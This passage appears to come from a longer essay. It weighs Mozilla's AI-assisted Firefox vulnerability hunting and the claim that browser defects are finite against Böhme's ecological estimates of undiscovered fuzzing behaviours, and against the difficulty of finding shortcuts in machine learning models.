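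Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws in risky code, but too many of their reports were wrong. In the new system, Mozilla gives the model a file, tells it that this part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find and demonstrate the bug. The model then writes and runs a test case meant to trigger the bug, so Mozilla can discard suspected bugs that the model can't reproduce. Many copies of the model work on different files at once. The rest of the work includes removing duplicate reports, judging how serious each bug is, and fixing it. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

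Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger a high-rated bug. A moderate bug would be just as serious except that it requires the victim to do something unusual, and a low one is more annoying than dangerous.

Even a bug with a high rating may not be enough for an attack. Mozilla usually bases the rating on the type of memory error and doesn't try to build a working exploit. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted privileges, so an attacker generally has to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Some of the reports Mozilla published cover only the second half of such an attack, in which an attacker who already controls the sandboxed process escapes the sandbox.

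One of the bugs, in the code for the HTML "legend" element, was 15 years old. Another, in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, was 20 years old. A third let a web page overflow a 16-bit counter by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table. Fuzzers had missed that bug for years, even though the test case was tiny.

### Whether the defects will run out

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced the 271 bugs. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the developers don't yet know about, or have had no time to fix. The announcement ended by claiming that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will finally be able to find them all.

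The argument starts from the advantage attackers have long had over defenders, who must protect the whole program while an attacker can spend months of expert work on finding a single bug. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code better than others, and few people are skilled enough to find the remaining bugs by reading the code. If a machine can cheaply find anything that an expert could, the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla reports that it knows of no category of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It also says that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen. It expects that future models won't reveal entirely new forms of vulnerability, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part was correct.

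The first half of the claim hardly needs an argument, because any one version of Firefox has a limited amount of code. The evidence that defenders can find every bug is weaker than it looks, because a bug that neither people nor the model could find would be missing from both sets of findings. The close match between the two sets therefore can't show that no such bugs exist.

The code also keeps changing. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding bugs could then grow at least as fast as the models improve. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the latent bugs. Its system was still mainly searching files and functions that people or automated signals had singled out, and Mozilla planned to have it check every new code change too.

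The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided defenders can fix bugs and get the fixes to users quickly. One of his readers replied that people find more bugs every time they look harder at software. The reader argued that nobody can get a correct program by writing an incorrect one and removing the errors, and that programmers should instead design programs to work and prove that they do.

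Other critics disputed the figure of 271 bugs. *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that the official advisory for Firefox 150 listed only 41 vulnerabilities and credited Claude with three. Mozilla's explanation is that three of the 41 entries were groups of 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total, 316, is higher than 271 because other methods had found some of the bugs. The three bugs credited to Anthropic came from separate, earlier work. This accounts for the different counts, but it's still unclear how many of the 271 bugs an attacker could have used, because Mozilla didn't generally test that.

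### After April

If Firefox were running out of bugs, the number of fixes should eventually fall. Mozilla's chart stops at April, and the later evidence is hard to compare with it. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), who work on security at Mozilla, wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases included more security fixes. TecStudio reported in a Brazilian news article, *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 security flaws and that OpenAI's tools had helped to find them.

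That is more than five times the highest monthly total of 2025, in a single release, but only about half as many as in Firefox 150, which fixed roughly 354 bugs (316 grouped ones plus 38 with their own entries). However, Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September. Mozilla's list of advisories shows versions 158 to 161 coming out two weeks apart, so each had less time to accumulate fixes. The rate in October was clearly still far above that of 2025, but it is unclear whether it had fallen since April.

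Mozilla also now gives every bug its own entry, whereas it used to group the memory errors it found itself, according to a note in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). The number of entries rose from 41 in Firefox 150 to 167 in Firefox 159 although the number of bugs roughly halved, so comparing entries alone would be misleading. Braun and Kerschbaumer also warn against comparing different companies by such counts, because companies don't have to publish an entry for a bug they discover themselves.

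Other models have continued to find serious flaws. The advisory for Firefox 158 credits an OpenAI researcher with at least six that Mozilla rated high. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and verify software weaknesses, had identified 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of the 81 may have been fixed in Firefox 159, which had 167 fixes, and some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. Either way, after half a year of intensive fixing, the browser still had serious bugs for another model to find.

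Even if the monthly number had fallen, the drop could have meant that fewer bugs remained or only that people had searched less. To tell these apart, testers need a measure that accounts for the amount of searching.

### Estimating what testers have not found

Böhme (2018) borrowed such a measure from ecology in *STADS*. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest can't catch every species, so they estimate what they have missed from the species they have caught only once or twice. Böhme treats each test input as a specimen and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind is approximately

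Û = f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate. If 12 kinds of failure appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 10,000 tests at random. Its result will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the 12 results that appeared once, which has a probability of 12/10,000. The next test is a random draw from the same source, so the probability that its result will be new is about the same.

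The estimate doesn't tell us how many kinds remain. A chance of 0.12% could come from 12 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 tests, or from 1,200 kinds that each occur once in a million. A second formula gives a rough number of undiscovered kinds, where f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice:

f₁² / (2f₂)

Böhme demonstrated both on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The fuzzer AFL ran for a week and recorded the path each input took through the code.

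| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance of a new path with the next input | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated paths still to find | 1,427 | 107 |

No input crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it finds a new path. AFL by itself displays only the time since it last found a new path, which is a poor guide because it can change by a factor of thousands within seconds.

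The estimates of missing paths were much less reliable than they appear in the table. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. If that total is right, about 460 paths were missing after 12 hours and about 310 after 24, so the 12-hour estimate was roughly three times too high and the 24-hour estimate was roughly three times too low.

Some computer scientists have doubted that any such estimate is possible for software. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because nearby points behave similarly, but John Rushby argued in 1992 that programs have no such continuity, so a test gives no information about untested cases. Böhme (2018) replies in *Assurance in Software Testing* that the ecological formulas don't depend on continuity, only on random samples and a way to tell one kind from another.

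In practice, testers often rely on judgement. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or what risk of an undiscovered flaw was acceptable, and individual security researchers mostly decided from experience when to stop.

### One estimate for each way of testing

The Good–Turing estimate applies only to tests generated in the same way as those already run. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can produce. The way AFL generates tests can also change during a run, because it makes new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code. One lucky discovery can therefore give it access to a whole region of the program. After 10 minutes, AFL had executed 70.5% of the statements in the image library's code. A similar formula predicted 71.7% after 15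 minutes, but the real figure was 83.3%.

The jump in Firefox's numbers shows the same limit on a larger scale. Suppose the 12 failures in 10,000 tests had come from a Firefox fuzzer, and Mozilla had kept running it until every kind of failure it had found had appeared at least twice. The estimate would then have been zero. That could have been nearly correct for the fuzzer even with the table overflow still in the code, because the fuzzer hardly ever produced a table with so many rows. A model that reads the code and works out what would break it generates tests in a different way. Its discoveries show how little the fuzzer's estimate tells us about the whole program, even if that estimate was correct for the fuzzer's own tests.

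Testers can also count only the failures they recognize. Böhme gives the example of privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights that the system should have refused. A fuzzer that watches for memory errors could trigger this without detecting it. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random, so a chance of 1 in 1.3 million per input doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

A search for shortcuts could use the same formula. UNMASK gave GPT-4o examples in batches and collected the patterns it proposed. A developer could count the patterns that came from only one batch and estimate how likely the next batch is to produce a new one. The estimate would help the developer decide when to stop, but it would not cover cues that GPT-4o never proposes or that the pipeline can't express in code. The developer would also need a rule for when two proposals describe the same cue.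 The collages of digits, vehicles and clothing showed that the number of cues depends on how finely someone divides them.

I.i.d. testing generates test cases by drawing them from the same distribution as the training data. If a hospital ran a pneumonia detector on a million of its own scans and found no new kind of error in the last hundred thousand, it could correctly conclude that another of its scans would probably not reveal one, but it would have learned almost nothing about the detector's errors on scans from elsewhere.

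### Without a specification

Howard and colleagues' definition seems to fit shortcuts well. If we replace the intended program with the intended rule, a shortcut shows up as the set of inputs on which the model's answer differs from the rule's. The difficulty is writing down the intended rule. A programmer can state in one line that a text must not exceed 512 characters, but nobody can state in full what makes a picture a waterbird, which is why we train a network to recognise one. The labelled examples take the place of a specification, and they can fit two rules equally well, as the coloured digits showed.

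Firefox doesn't have a complete specification either. It can manage without one because some behaviour is wrong whatever the browser is supposed to do. Using memory after releasing it, for example, is an error on any web page, and a tool called AddressSanitizer detects it automatically. This is why Mozilla's system could discard so many false suspicions without asking a person. A network that classifies a bird by its background produces no such signal, because it does the same kind of arithmetic as a network that uses the bird, and its answer is usually right.

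Some of the Firefox bugs were closer to shortcuts in this respect. In one, a sandboxed process that an attacker had taken over could send any picture to the privileged part of the browser, which would decode it as wallpaper. This did not cause a crash, so the model had to work out that the privileged part should not trust a picture from that source. Mozilla describes this kind of reasoning as difficult to automate. Identifying a shortcut nearly always requires a similar judgement about whether a model should use a particular cue.

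Mozilla's optimism that people and models can find every defect also depends on people having built Firefox in parts they could understand. Training doesn't require a network to have such parts, and when researchers looked for the block of layers responsible for a shortcut, they found that no single block was. Mozilla warns about software becoming too complex for people to follow, and machine learning has had this problem from the start.

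### Repairs, attackers and accuracy

A security fix is usually local. A programmer changes the faulty code and reruns the test case to confirm that the bug is gone. The change can introduce a new bug, but correcting the XSLT code doesn't make the colour picker less secure, so each fix normally leaves one bug fewer. By contrast, retraining the UrbanCars models to ignore the background made them rely more on the object beside the car. Fixing 271 shortcuts one at a time could therefore leave a developer with a model that fails in different places, and the developer would have to retest the earlier repairs after each new one.

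This gives Firefox bugs a natural unit for counting, which shortcuts lack. People disagreed about whether to count 41 entries or several hundred bugs, but they could settle what each number meant by looking at the individual fixes.

Software vulnerabilities mostly need an adversary to do harm. Ordinary websites don't have tables with 65,536 rows, so that bug could sit in the browser for years without causing trouble. Accidental shortcuts do harm without an adversary, as when a hospital buys a different scanner. Howard and colleagues' model can cover both, since they note that the "threat" in it can also stand for accidental failures in a system's surroundings. But whether the concern is accidents or attacks affects what someone defending a machine learning model should look for first. It makes sense to start with the cues most likely to change when guarding against accidents, but the planted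 triggers showed that even a very rare cue can be dangerous when there is an attacker.

The biggest difference is that a shortcut often improves the score developers use to judge their work. A missing length check does nothing useful for Firefox, so nobody has a reason to keep it. The pneumonia detector trained on scans from two hospitals did so well on new scans from those hospitals largely because it could tell the hospitals apart. A developer who removed that ability would see the score fall and might reasonably think the repair had failed.

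Shortcuts are more like the attack surface than like vulnerabilities, because removing them can also remove something useful. An open network connection exposes the system, but closing it also removes whatever the connection was used for. Microsoft reduced the attack surface of Windows Server 2003 partly by leaving features off until someone needed them. A developer can similarly crop the metal markers out of X-rays or replace the background of a photograph with grey. But software usually has separate entry points for separate features, whereas the same pixels in a scan can carry both signs of disease and traces of a particular machine. Cropping out every region that could be used to identify the hospital would have removed most of an average NIH scan.

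### Removing a whole class of flaws

Mozilla's most encouraging result was that an earlier change to Firefox stopped attacks by the model. In JavaScript, the language of web pages and parts of Firefox, many objects inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype, so altering a prototype can change how all of those objects behave. In recent years, security researchers had several times used this trick in the privileged part of the browser to escape the sandbox. Rather than fix each case separately, Mozilla froze these prototypes by default so that nothing could alter them. The logs of the AI search contain many attempts to escape this way, and the frozen prototypes stopped them.

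In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, the security consultant Brian Honan took this as support for building security into software from the design stage. Unlike ordinary fixes, this approach doesn't require knowing how many such bugs there are. According to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), Mozilla hopes to do the same for some attacks that insert malicious code into web pages, by having the browser clean up risky content without changes to the website's own code.

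Safer design also has limits. The programming language Rust prevents many common memory errors, but Mozilla says it can't halt all other work to rewrite decades of older code in Rust. Protective layers can also have bugs. The AI search found a gap in the checks of RLBox, which isolates third-party code libraries within Firefox.

This approach carries over to machine learning better than bug hunting does. The convolutional network in the stars and moons example discarded position, so it could not learn any shortcut based on position alone, including ones its designers had not thought of. Balancing the data can rule out a much larger class of shortcuts. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, the metal markers, the image compression and every other sign of the hospital, including signs nobody had identified, no longer helped to predict the disease. The i.i.d.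 test then became a good guide to performance at Indiana.

The developers needed to know which hospital each scan came from, but not to list the cues. But balancing the hospitals would not have removed differences between wards in the same hospital, or stopped a network from using a chest tube to detect a collapsed lung. Mozilla could freeze the prototypes because the browser worked without changing them. A developer can rule out a class of cues in the same way only if the model doesn't need those cues for the task, and someone still has to think of the class.
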